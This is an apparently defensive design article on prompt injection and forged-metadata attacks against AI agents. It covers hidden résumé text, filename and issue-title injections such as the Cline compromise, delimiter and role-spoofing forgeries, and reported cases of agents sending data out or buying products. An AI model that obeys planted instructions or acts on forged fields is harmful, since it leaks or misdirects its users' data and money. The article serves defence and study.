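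### How common hidden text is

The best count of hidden text in files comes from job applications. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ for text that software extracts but a human reader can't see. They found it in 2,030 résumés, about 1%, which they consider a conservative estimate.

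More than 90% of these résumés contained no instructions. Their hidden text listed extra skills, invented experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement. The paper's percentages and counts imply that about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction, such as a demand to hire the applicant. None of them used the computer-generated strings of nonsense that some researchers use to steer a model.

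The trend is less alarming than the total. In the collection that covers six and a half years, the share with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the other collection, the estimated number of résumés with hidden text kept growing because the number of applications grew.

Returning only closed values would block instructions hidden in a résumé, but not hidden claims about skills. If a résumé lists ten years of Python experience in white type, a tool that returns years of experience may well return ten. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why applicants prefer invented facts to hidden instructions. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites this as a finding, but Zhang and colleagues offered it only as a hypothesis.

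Screening files for attacks before the agent reads them is a poor substitute for limiting access. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text. Two caught 7 and 5 of the 100. The third caught 87, but it also flagged nearly all the résumés without hidden text.

Designers have less evidence about web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google searched an archive of 2 to 3 billion pages a month and saw malicious injections increase by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without knowing the share of pages affected, a designer can't use this figure to estimate how likely an agent is to encounter an injection. Google and the security company Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found no sophisticated coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found a page with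 complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money.

Neither set of figures covers supplier invoices. Hidden text may be less common in invoices than in job applications, because applicants have an unusually strong motive to influence automated screening, but a single fraudulent invoice can cost far more than a bad shortlist.

### What the agent loses by not reading

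Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a booking assistant that looks for free slots in a user's calendar. Other people can add events, and the descriptions may contain injections, so one proposed design shows the assistant the times of events but not their descriptions. This probably makes the assistant less useful, though the paper lists no such loss. The assistant can see that Tuesday from two to three is taken, but not that the entry says "can move if necessary", or that the meeting is in another city and the user needs two hours to get back.

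A database agent loses more by not seeing the contents. In another of the paper's designs, the model writes a query and a program to analyse the results, but never sees the rows returned. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the agent then can't judge whether the data is sufficient to answer the question. Suppose a manager asks how a product sold last year, and the database lists the product under a code instead of its name. The query finds nothing, and the agent, which can't see the result, presents an empty chart instead of trying again.

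Closed values can restore some of this feedback. The controller could report the number of rows, the number of blank fields, and the earliest and latest dates. An agent that learns its query returned zero rows can rewrite it. But if the query returns 500 rows of orders when the manager asked about completed sales, all three values may look normal.

The filing agent has the same weakness. If the PDF converter breaks and returns empty text, a classifier might label all 1,000 files "not an invoice", and an agent that sees only the labels has little reason to doubt them. The designer can add a label for unreadable files and show the user how many files received each label, so that a company that normally gets 200 invoices a month will notice a total of zero.

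### Whether newer models can read freely

These losses would be unnecessary if the acting model could read anything without following a stranger's instructions. Recent models have come much closer. The table shows results from the system cards (safety reports) that developers published with their models in 2026.

| Model | Test | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% |
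| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks, average | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks, average | 0.21% |

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, and the table gives the remaining 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the figure for Sol and notes that it is not the probability of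 a breach in real use. OpenAI trained Astra against automated attacks from the same GPT-Red project that supplied the test, so Astra may look stronger than it would against an unfamiliar attacker.

A single percentage also doesn't show how much the success rate depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 31.5% per attempt in a browser without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A company that runs the model in its own software may not have those safeguards.

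The main reason for doubt is research on adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies a defence and keeps revising the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way. Broadly, a program proposes many attacks, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best to write the next batch. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

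One of the 12 defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model keeps following the request. A fixed list of attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against this defence. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, often by presenting the malicious step as something the agent had to do before finishing the user's task.

The study assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and predates every model in the table, so Opus 5 and Astra might not fail as badly. Still, it shows that a low score against known attacks is weak evidence about an attacker who adapts.

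Later studies of newer models found lower rates, but the attacks still sometimes worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers who try repeatedly can succeed much more often. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

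Some attacks are particularly well suited to filing agents. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested injections in a set of tasks that included legal filings. One of the most effective redirected a confidential email to the wrong person, and it worked up to 88.2% of the time on GPT-5.2. Across all injections in these tasks, the attack success rate was 58.1% against GPT-5.4 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6, each running in its developer's agent software.

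An attack can also do damage without achieving its goal. In the *INFUSE* (2026) tests, only 8.4% of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but the share of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. A filing agent could similarly refuse every instruction from strangers and still leave a quarter of the invoices unsorted.

It may also be easier to bias a model's judgement than to make it misuse a tool. Search Engine Journal describes a study in which Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin hid text in 100 research papers and had ChatGPT and Gemini review them. Hidden requests for a positive review worked more than 98% of the time on both models. An agent that reads full résumés to rank them could be biased in the same way, even if it would never email a file to a stranger.

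The newest models resist attacks well enough for some agents to read files freely. A failure rate of 0.2% per attack is probably acceptable if a user picks a few documents and the agent holds little private data and cannot send anything out. The shared folder is riskier because strangers can upload as many attempts as they like and the agent can email other people's contracts. Sorting requires only a category, so reading the files in full would add risk for almost no benefit. A resistant model is still useful as a second layer of defense, although these rates mostly measure whether a model follows planted instructions, not whether it relies on a forged sender or record number.

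### Opening only the undecided files

A common compromise is to handle most files using only their metadata and open the rest. In an invented example, an agent can file 900 of the 1,000 files in a shared folder by their hash, basic type and uploading account. The remaining 100 are PDFs from unfamiliar accounts, and the acting model reads them in full. Ten of the 1,000 files contain an injection, and each injection the model reads has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others.

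| Where the ten malicious files are | Malicious files opened | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, if the agent reads all 1,000 files | 10 | 18% |
| Spread evenly, if it reads only the 100 | 1 on average | 2% |
| Mostly from unfamiliar accounts, if it reads only the 100 | 8 | 15% |
| All made ambiguous on purpose, if it reads only the 100 | 10 | 18% |

Exposure falls tenfold if the malicious files are spread evenly. But an even spread is unlikely, because the agent opens the files it knows least about, and those tend to come from strangers. The third row is probably closer to a real folder.

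Sorting files by metadata gives no protection against an attacker who understands the sorting rule. The attacker can upload a PDF of ordinary size from a new account, and the agent will open it because the metadata doesn't show where it belongs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same weakness in a recruiting tool that passes only the best-matching résumés to a model. An applicant can tailor a résumé to the public job advertisement to make sure it is passed on.

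Opening fewer files does not limit the damage from a successful attack. An acting model that has read one malicious file still has its tools, so it can misfile or email any of the 1,000 files. The designer should therefore avoid a rule that lets the acting model open undecided files. The 100 undecided PDFs can instead go to an employee, or to a model without tools that returns only a category. An attacker can still get a file opened either way, but its text doesn't reach the model that can send email.

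## Choosing which metadata fields the agent may see

Even if the acting model never sees a file's contents, it can read a stranger's words in the file's name, title or author field, and perhaps in the name of a folder that contains it. The designer therefore has to decide what the model receives from each field.

### Names and titles that carried instructions

The clearest evidence comes from coding agents, which often list a project's files before doing anything else. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight of them. Three always put a listing of the project folder in the prompt, and the other five could get one through a tool. The listing includes subfolders, so an attacker can put a file anywhere in the project and its name can reach the agent without anyone opening the file.

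The security firm Tenable tried this on two products in 2025. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a test of Copilot Chat 0.28.0, in agent mode with Claude Sonnet 4. The test folder contained a text file whose name was an instruction for any AI assistant to open the file and do what it said. When the user typed any message, even "hello", Copilot could follow the instruction in the filename, read the file and run a script that sent data to an outside website. The attack did not work every time, and Tenable gives no success rate. Some steps also needed the user's approval, which a hurried user might give without understanding them.

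Microsoft replied that this was not a security vulnerability because its editor asks users whether they trust a folder before opening it. The company planned no fix.

The same trick worked on Windsurf 1.10.7 running the SWE-1 model. In Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename*, the user asked for help getting started with a project, and the agent sent information to an outside web page without asking for approval. Windsurf also pointed to the trust question and had not released a fix when Tenable published its advisory in October 2025. Tenable objects that answering "no" turns off the AI chat, so the question only protects people who give up the assistant. This seems right, and it also applies to the shared folder, where the company already knows it can't trust everyone who uploads.

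In both tests, the name only pointed to the file, which held the rest of the attack. A metadata-only agent has no tool for reading contents, so it could not have read the rest. But a name can also contain a complete instruction, such as a request to forward another file.

The Eclipse Foundation's *Identified Vulnerabilities in Eclipse Theia AI Features* reports that instructions in a folder name could also influence the agent in Theia, a platform for building programming tools. An attacker could combine this with a second weakness to steal data. The agent wrote a link to an image, and loading the image sent the data to the attacker's server. With certain project settings, the attacker could run commands instead. The user only had to download the project, open it and send a chat message. The report gives no success rates.

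The most serious known case began with the title of a bug report. In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up Claude to sort issues (bug reports and requests), which anyone with a GitHub account can post. Claude could also run shell commands. Adnan Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the system pasted each issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message, containing an instruction to install a package. When Claude installed the package, it ran Khan's code. This worked in every test on a copy of the project with Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker could then plant files in a cache that Cline's nightly release process also used, and steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

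Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline's developers acted only after Khan published it on 9 February. In Cline's *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) admits that the developers then deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used it to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The release was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads. The harm was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the attacker changed nothing else.

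Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traces the theft to an issue from 28 January. The issue's author copied the injection from Khan's public test project into the title, then renamed the issue "user error" about five minutes later. Rizwan confirms the flaw and the misused credential but doesn't mention this issue, so the connection depends on Bargury's reconstruction. The title was about 240 characters long, and most file systems allow names of 255 bytes, so a file name could hold an instruction that long.

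Emails and calendar events have the same weakness. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants with simple prompts in the subject lines of emails and invitations. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) reproduces one of these subject lines. It is about 500 characters long and contains instructions for the assistant to wait until the user types a phrase such as "thank you" and then open a video call that streams the user to the attacker. Google responded by adding confirmations for sensitive actions, handling links more strictly, and using classifiers to detect injections.

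There is less evidence about metadata inside PDFs and photographs. tianpan.co (2026) claims that parsing libraries extract a PDF's author and subject fields and a photo's embedded data, and that applications often pass these straight to models. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) lists metadata fields among the places where an attacker can hide instructions in a document, and *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) mentions them among the methods of earlier attacks. These brief mentions don't demonstrate an attack on a particular agent. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, built 9,774 PDFs with hidden instructions, but hid the text in the pages rather than in the title or author field. An attack through metadata is still plausible, because a caption, like a file name, gives the agent text written by a stranger.

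### Four questions for each field

A designer can take the fields one at a time and ask the following questions.

1. Which decision uses the field? If none does, the agent shouldn't get it.
2. Who can write the value? What matters is who chose the words, not which account saved the file. If an employee saves an attachment under its original name, the name is still the sender's.
3. Is it free text or a closed value?
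4. How long can it be? The answer should be the limit that the system enforces, not the usual length.

The table applies these questions to the filing agent.

| Field | Who can write it | Free text, and how long | Decision it could inform | What the agent should get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File name | The uploader | Yes, usually up to 255 bytes | Finding a file that the user names | An internal identifier |
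| Folder name | The company, or an outsider who uploads a folder | Yes, usually up to 255 bytes per level | Where to put a file | Names of folders the company created, identifiers for the rest |
| Extension | The uploader | Yes, nearly as long as the name | Which program should open the file | Nothing, because the detected type replaces it |
| Detected type | Software, from contents the uploader controls | No | Which program should open the file | One of the accepted types, or "other" |
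| Size | The receiving system, though the uploader can pad the file | No | Whether to set aside a huge file | The number |
| Hash | The receiving system, from the contents | No, 64 characters for a common type | Which files are duplicates | The identifier of the matching file |
| Arrival time | The receiving system | No | Which files to archive | The time |
| Sender address | The sender, when creating the account | Partly, up to 64 characters before the @ sign | Whether a known supplier sent the file | A contact number, or "unknown" |
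| Subject | The sender | Yes, often hundreds of characters | What the message is about | Nothing, or a category |
| Document title | Whoever made the file | Yes, with no short limit | What the document is about | Nothing, or a category |
| Author | Whoever made the file | Yes, with no short limit | None, because anyone can type any name | Nothing |
| Photo caption | Whoever made the file | Yes, with no short limit | What the photo shows | Nothing, or a category |

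File extensions are less safe than they look, because an extension is whatever follows the last dot in a file's name. An attacker can put a whole sentence there, and the agent will see it unless the controller checks the extension against a list of allowed extensions.

The owner of an email address chooses the part before the @ sign and perhaps the domain, so the address can contain words of their choosing. Authentication by the mail service shows that the message came from that address, but it doesn't make the address safe for the model to read.

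An agent searching a photo archive for pictures of a particular event might need captions, while the filing agent can ignore them. The designer should therefore choose the fields again when the agent gets a new task.

One text field is enough to expose an otherwise safe record to attack. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) considers an attacker who controls only the text label naming each measurement's source, not the numbers, perhaps by registering their own data source. Similarly, a listing of sizes, times and hashes is exposed if it also includes file names.

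The company also has a reason to withhold file names that no attacker wrote. If it uses a model on another firm's servers, every name it shows the agent leaves the company. Kunkel and Doosthosseini (2026) point out in *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* that titles can reveal sensitive context. For example, a file called "Severance agreement" followed by an employee's name suggests that the employee is leaving, even if nobody opens the file.

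### How much an attacker can fit in a field

Capacity gives a rough way to compare fields. A field with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A field with eight possible categories carries at most 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A 255-byte file name carries up to 2,040 bits, at 8 bits per byte.

| Field | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
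| Invoice or not | 2 | 1 bit |
| Category | 8 | 3 bits |
| Page count from 1 to 10,000 | 10,000 | About 13 bits |
| Size in bytes, up to 10 MB | 10 million | About 23 bits |
| File name | Nearly 2²⁰⁴⁰ | Up to 2,040 bits |

The last figure is slightly too high because file systems forbid a few characters, but this hardly changes the comparison. One file name can carry as much information as 680 category labels. The name in Tenable's Windsurf test had about 140 characters, just over half the available space.

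Capacity adds up across files. If an attacker uploads 1,000 files and influences a 3-bit category for each, the labels together carry 3,000 bits, more than a full-length file name. The acting model still sees only a list such as "invoice, contract, invoice, other", in words the designer chose. An attacker could encode a message in the order of the labels, but the model would have no key to decode it, and the attacker has no text field in which to supply one.

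The total matters only if a model reads the combined output as text. Suppose the designer adds a field for the first letter of the supplier's name, so that the agent can sort files alphabetically. Each letter carries less than 5 bits, but if the agent lists the files in order of arrival, an attacker can invent suppliers whose first letters spell out an instruction. *Hiding in Plain Floats* (2026) studies a related method of hiding text in numbers that later software turns back into words.

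The designer can prevent this by using whole words from a fixed list instead of letters or fragments, and by never letting a program join values from different files into one string. Giving the agent totals, such as "212 invoices, 90 contracts", also helps when it doesn't need the individual labels.

A field that holds very little data can still hold a false value. A single bit that means "this supplier's bank details are verified" could release a payment, while a name of 2,040 bits has no effect if the agent never sees it. In *Hiding in Plain Floats*, one of the planted texts is an invented failing grade for a file, which the model repeats as fact. A field with only two values, "pass" and "fail", could hold the same false grade. For decisions about money, the controller should therefore rely on facts that the company recorded itself, such as which account uploaded the file.

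### Remedies and their costs

Replacing file names with internal identifiers gives the strongest protection. The model receives only a reference such as file-0507, and the controller looks up the real name in a table when it carries out an action. However, the agent loses the useful information in accurate names. It can't infer from the name "Invoice March" that a file is probably an invoice, so it needs to get the category from another source. Logs also become harder to read without the table. How the controller generates and presents identifiers also matters, because an attacker may try to forge them.

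Type detection replaces the extension with a type determined from the file's bytes. This catches a program disguised as a PDF, but more precise detection requires more parsing, and detection works poorly for some formats. For example, a spreadsheet saved as plain text has no marker in its opening bytes, so the software has to guess. The controller can add a yes-or-no field for whether the extension matches the detected type, to flag suspicious files without showing the agent the extension.

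Fixed vocabularies work well for folders and senders. The company lists its destination folders and approved suppliers, and the model sees only entries from those lists. The lists need maintenance, because a new supplier shows up as "unknown" until an employee adds it, and an agent that may only choose existing folders can't create one for a new project. If the controller automatically accepted new categories proposed by the agent, the list would no longer be fixed.

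Limits on length and characters leave the agent some readable text, but they don't reliably keep out instructions. A 40-character limit would have cut off both names that Tenable used, but a short instruction still fits, and an attacker can spread a longer one over several files. Fifty names of 40 characters hold 2,000 characters, and the attacker can number them so that they sort in the right order. The limits also damage legitimate names. Two long names may become identical when the controller shortens them, and a rule that allows only unaccented letters makes names in Arabic or Chinese unreadable.

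Even very plain text can influence a model. *NameTrap* (2026) describes an attack that steers coding agents with variable names alone. The attacker renames the variables in an unfinished program to suggest an insecure way of completing it, and the agent then completes it. A character filter has nothing to remove, because the names contain no spaces or explicit instructions. An agent might similarly favour a file called "approved_by_finance", although *NameTrap* tested only code. Length and character limits are therefore best kept for names that employees wrote, where accidents are a bigger worry than attacks.

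The controller can also show file names to the user while withholding them from the model. If the model writes "I moved file-0507 to Finance", the controller replaces "file-0507" with the real name on the user's screen. The controller must save the model's original message in the conversation, because saving the displayed version would put the real name into the model's context at the next step. It should also display the name as plain text, so that any link or image markup in the name isn't rendered.

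This arrangement can fail if the user copies a strange file name into the chat. The name then becomes part of the user's request, which the model gives the most weight. The program can reduce this risk by letting the user click on a file to insert its identifier into the message instead.

### Finding a file by name

Users will still ask for files by name. If someone types "find the file called Taxes 2025", the model knows the name from the user's request but can't read the names in the folder. Ordinary code can check for a match instead.

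1. The model calls a search tool with the text "Taxes 2025".
2. The controller simplifies this text and every stored name in the same way. It ignores capital letters, punctuation and extensions, so that "taxes_2025.pdf" also matches.
3. The controller returns the identifiers of the matching files, with a few closed values about each.
4. If exactly one file matches and the user uploaded it, the model continues with that identifier.
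5. If several files match, the controller shows their names to the user, who picks one. The model receives only the identifier of the chosen file.

The model might receive the following result.

| Identifier | Match | Uploaded by | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| file-0507 | Exact | The user | 12 February |
| file-0871 | Exact | Unknown outsider | 2 October |

As the second row shows, an outsider who guesses that somebody will look for a tax file can still upload a fake one with the same name. The name can't give the model an instruction, but it can put the wrong file in the results. The result therefore includes the uploader, and the controller shouldn't simply return the newest match.

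Exact matching fails if the user misremembers the file's name. The controller can allow for spelling mistakes by counting how many letters differ. The model can also try other words, such as "tax return", and see how many files match each. Since the model wrote these search terms, the match counts give it some information about the names without exposing it to a stranger's text.

Vaguer requests are harder because people often remember when they used a document or what it was about, but not its name. Kunkel and Doosthosseini's prototype finds old chats partly by title, topic and date, and sends the titles to the model. Sending titles is reasonable for a user's own chats but risky for files uploaded by strangers. For a request such as "find the quote for the new roof", the controller could give the file names to a separate model without tools and accept only identifiers in return. An attacker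 could still influence which file that model picks, so the user should confirm the choice before the agent sends the file to anyone.

The controller must also treat names as data. According to Bargury, the account that attacked Cline had targeted a test project of the software company New Relic a day earlier. That project's automation inserted the names of branches (parallel versions of the code) into shell commands, so a specially written name could run as a command. The same could happen to a filing system that builds a "move" command by pasting in the file's name. The controller should pass the name to the operating system separately from the command, or store each file under its identifier and keep the original name only in a database.

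## Keeping metadata from being forged inside the model's input

A file listing can be accurate when it leaves the controller and still mislead the model. The model receives the listing as one string of text, which mixes facts the controller recorded, such as each file's owner, with any text a stranger wrote. In an agent data injection attack on a file listing, the stranger's text imitates the listing's layout, so the model may mistake it for another entry and act on an owner or identifier that the attacker invented.

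### A second entry in the file listing

Suppose uploaders can add a short description to each file, and the agent's listing includes it. An employee asks the agent to send every invoice from Harlow Paper, an approved supplier, to accounting. An outsider has uploaded a fake invoice, which the controller stores as file-0612 with the owner "unknown outsider".

The outsider's description begins with a few ordinary words, followed by characters that look like the end of the description and of the whole entry. The rest is laid out like a new entry, with its own identifier, owner and category. The model may therefore treat the text as entries for two files, although the controller's database still contains only one.

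| Entry | Identifier | Owner | Category | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | file-0612 | Unknown outsider | Invoice | The controller's database |
| Apparent | file-0612 | Harlow Paper | Invoice | The description in the real entry |

The apparent entry matches the request, so the agent emails file-0612 to accounting as an invoice from Harlow Paper. The email tool accepts the call because file-0612 exists. The description contains no instructions, and the agent is doing what the employee asked.

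The attacker has to know the identifier in advance, which is easy if the controller numbers files in order or the upload page displays the number. Choi and colleagues used predictable numbers in the same way against three agents that operate web browsers: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. These agents number the buttons and texts on a page. A planted product review contained a fake "Read More" button labelled with the number of the page's real "Buy Now" button. An agent asked to summarise the reviews tried to click "Read More", but clicked "Buy Now" and bought the product.

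Attackers can also forge the owner of a piece of text. In another of the paper's attacks, a comment on a GitHub issue included text made to look like a second comment from a project maintainer. When asked to apply the maintainer's fix, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ran the attacker's command after the user approved it. When connected to an email account, ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong sender for a message whose body imitated a second email.

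### The difference from instruction injection

Choi and colleagues use the same notation for both forms of indirect prompt injection. The model receives instructions I and data. The data consists of trusted data T, which a tool or service generated itself, and untrusted data U, which an attacker can influence. The attacker embeds text A in the untrusted data, written U ∥ A. The sign ≈ means that two model outputs are almost the same.

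Instruction injection: LLM(I, (T, U ∥ A)) ≈ LLM(I ∥ A, (T, U))

Agent data injection: LLM(I, (T, U ∥ A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T ∥ A, U))

The left-hand sides are identical because in both attacks the attacker's text is in the untrusted data. A successful instruction injection makes the model respond as if that text were part of its instructions, while a successful agent data injection makes it respond as if the text were part of the trusted data, such as the owner column of the listing.

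The instructions I are the same on both sides of the second line, so the agent is still working on the user's task. Many defences therefore miss the attack. A filter that looks for commands finds none, and a monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request finds a match, because the user asked the agent to email invoices.

Agent data injection depends on the model getting the source of data wrong, but researchers have also used "data injection" more broadly. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, applied it to any malicious data without an explicit instruction, such as a phishing link that the agent copies from a news article into an email. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* used it for hidden claims about an applicant's experience. Both kinds of attack can work even when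 the model correctly identifies the text as coming from an untrusted source.

### Why escaping does not settle the matter

JSON puts each text value between quotation marks. If the description contains a quotation mark, the controller escapes it by writing a backslash in front of it. A JSON parser treats a quotation mark after a backslash as part of the text, so the description ends where the controller ended it, whatever the attacker typed.

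A language model receives the whole string as tokens, including the backslashes, and interprets it using patterns learned from other text rather than by applying these rules. Text with field names, colons and braces in the usual order looks like a record, and a few backslashes may not stop the model from treating it as one. The model can therefore find two records in a string where the parser finds only one.

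Choi and colleagues call the technique probabilistic delimiter injection. A delimiter is one or more characters that mark where a field or record begins or ends. Older attacks on databases and web pages also insert delimiters, but they target parsers, so they need exactly the right characters. Against a model, an approximation is often enough. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly ones, and 38.8% with dollar signs in place of quotation marks. No JSON parser would accept a dollar sign as a quotation mark, so a filter that blocks only the real delimiters would do little to stop these attacks.

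A forgery's overall structure matters more than its exact characters. Across six models, complete fake records succeeded 31.3 to 43.3% of the time, compared with 11.8 to 20.0% for stray fake fields that didn't form a proper record.

Models make a similar mistake about who sent a message. Developers separate the messages in a conversation with special tokens that can't occur inside a file or web page, because the software converts typed copies into ordinary text. A model could therefore always tell a user's message from a tool result by these tokens alone. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that models don't reliably do this. They planted typed imitations of the tokens in tool results, followed by text phrased like a user's request.

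The researchers measured how often each model carried out a malicious task when the user asked for it directly and when the request was planted in a tool result. Claude Opus 5 did so for 28.6% of direct requests and 29.7% of planted ones, and GPT-5.4 for 49.8% and 47.8%, so both models treated the two kinds of request much the same. The attacks were instruction injections, and the tools didn't escape any characters, so the results are weak evidence about forged file owners in JSON. But they show that even a model as resistant to ordinary injections as Opus 5 may not maintain a separation that is exact in the software.

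### How often models accept forged fields

Choi and colleagues first tested models without an agent around them. They wrote 157 test cases, 112 with JSON data (such as emails, calendar events and GitHub comments) and 45 with web pages. Each case asked a simple question about the data, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's data.

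Ten of the cases were listings of files in a cloud drive. The attacker controlled only the file name, and tried to change the identifier or file type that the model reported. The published JSON rates combine these with the other cases, so they don't show how often the attack succeeded on file listings.

The table gives the range across the six models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Utility is the share of questions a model answered correctly when there was no attack.

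| Defence | JSON: attack success | JSON: utility | Web pages: attack success | Web pages: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3–43.3% | 81.2–84.8% | 33.3–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Random characters, attacker makes no guess | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 0% | 97.8–100% |
| Random characters, attacker guesses them | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 60–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Stripping delimiters | 0–3.0% | 67.9–72.3% | 0–26.7% | 67.2–80.6% |

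The web-page attacks used the real delimiters, because the web agents the researchers examined don't escape them. Both OpenAI models failed every time, while Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed a third of the time, though these gaps may be partly chance. All the undefended web-page rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests each model faced only about 15 attacks of this kind.

For JSON, the random characters went at the end of each field name. The field "owner" might become "owner_k3v8q1", and an extra instruction told the model to trust only fields with the right ending. An attacker's fake "owner" field would lack that ending. Six lower-case letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations, so an attacker is very unlikely to guess the right one as long as the program picks new characters each time. On web pages, a random identifier replaced the number that labelled each button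 or piece of text.

Random suffixes cost most models little accuracy. The largest loss was Opus 4.5's, from 81.2 to 74.1%.

Surprisingly, the JSON attacks still failed when the attacker had the correct suffix. The paper counts this in the defence's favour but doesn't explain it. The extra instruction may have made the models read the structure more carefully, in which case secrecy wasn't the only protection. Designers shouldn't rely on this, because on web pages a correct guess fully restored the attack's success. Against Opus 4.5, the attack succeeded even more often with a known random identifier (73.3%) than with ordinary numbering and no defence (33.3%). The random part should therefore stay secret in both formats.

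Stripping removes quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from the untrusted fields before they reach the model. Many different characters can serve as fake delimiters, so the program has to remove a wide range, which damages web addresses, file paths and other legitimate text. The loss of 17 to 31 percentage points in web-page accuracy is too large for most agents. Stripping would be easier to accept for a short photo caption, which rarely needs brackets.

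### Results in a working agent

The second test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks for agents. Choi and colleagues took 96 of its user tasks, changed the tool results to JSON, and added 108 attacks that forge trusted fields. They used GPT-5.2 throughout.

Against an agent with no added defence, the benchmark's 935 existing instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time, while the forged fields succeeded 49.1% of the time. A low attack success rate on an ordinary injection benchmark is therefore almost no evidence of how well an agent resists forged fields.

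| Defence | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict | 0% | 36.5% |

Progent enforces rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. It stopped an attack when a rule covered the forged value, for example by fixing the recipient of an email. CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the acting model, also records where each value came from and checks this before a tool call. In strict mode it also counts indirect influence, such as a decision that depended on an untrusted value. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed only about a third of its legitimate tasks.

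The researchers also ran CaMeL without its data-flow rules. This leaves a basic dual-model design, where a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text and passes only extracted values to the acting model. The attack still succeeded 25.0% of the time because the forged structure misled the quarantined model. When asked for an email's sender, that model could return the name in the forged record, and the acting model then used the wrong sender.

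CaMeL's normal mode did barely better, at 23.1%. The researchers traced this to a bug that dropped the "untrusted" label from values the quarantined model extracted, so the rules didn't apply to them.

Detectors did worse than any of these. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which scans incoming text for injections, caught 34.9% of the instruction injections but none of the 108 forgeries. AlignmentCheck, which reviews the agent's actions, let 94 of the 108 through and referred the other 14 to a person. It gave the real reason in only one of the 14, so the reviewer would usually have been looking for the wrong problem.

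### How a fake list item gets past random field names

Random suffixes cut attack success to 3% or less in the model test, but only to 28.7% in the agent test. Most of the attacks that still worked added an item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in an account history.

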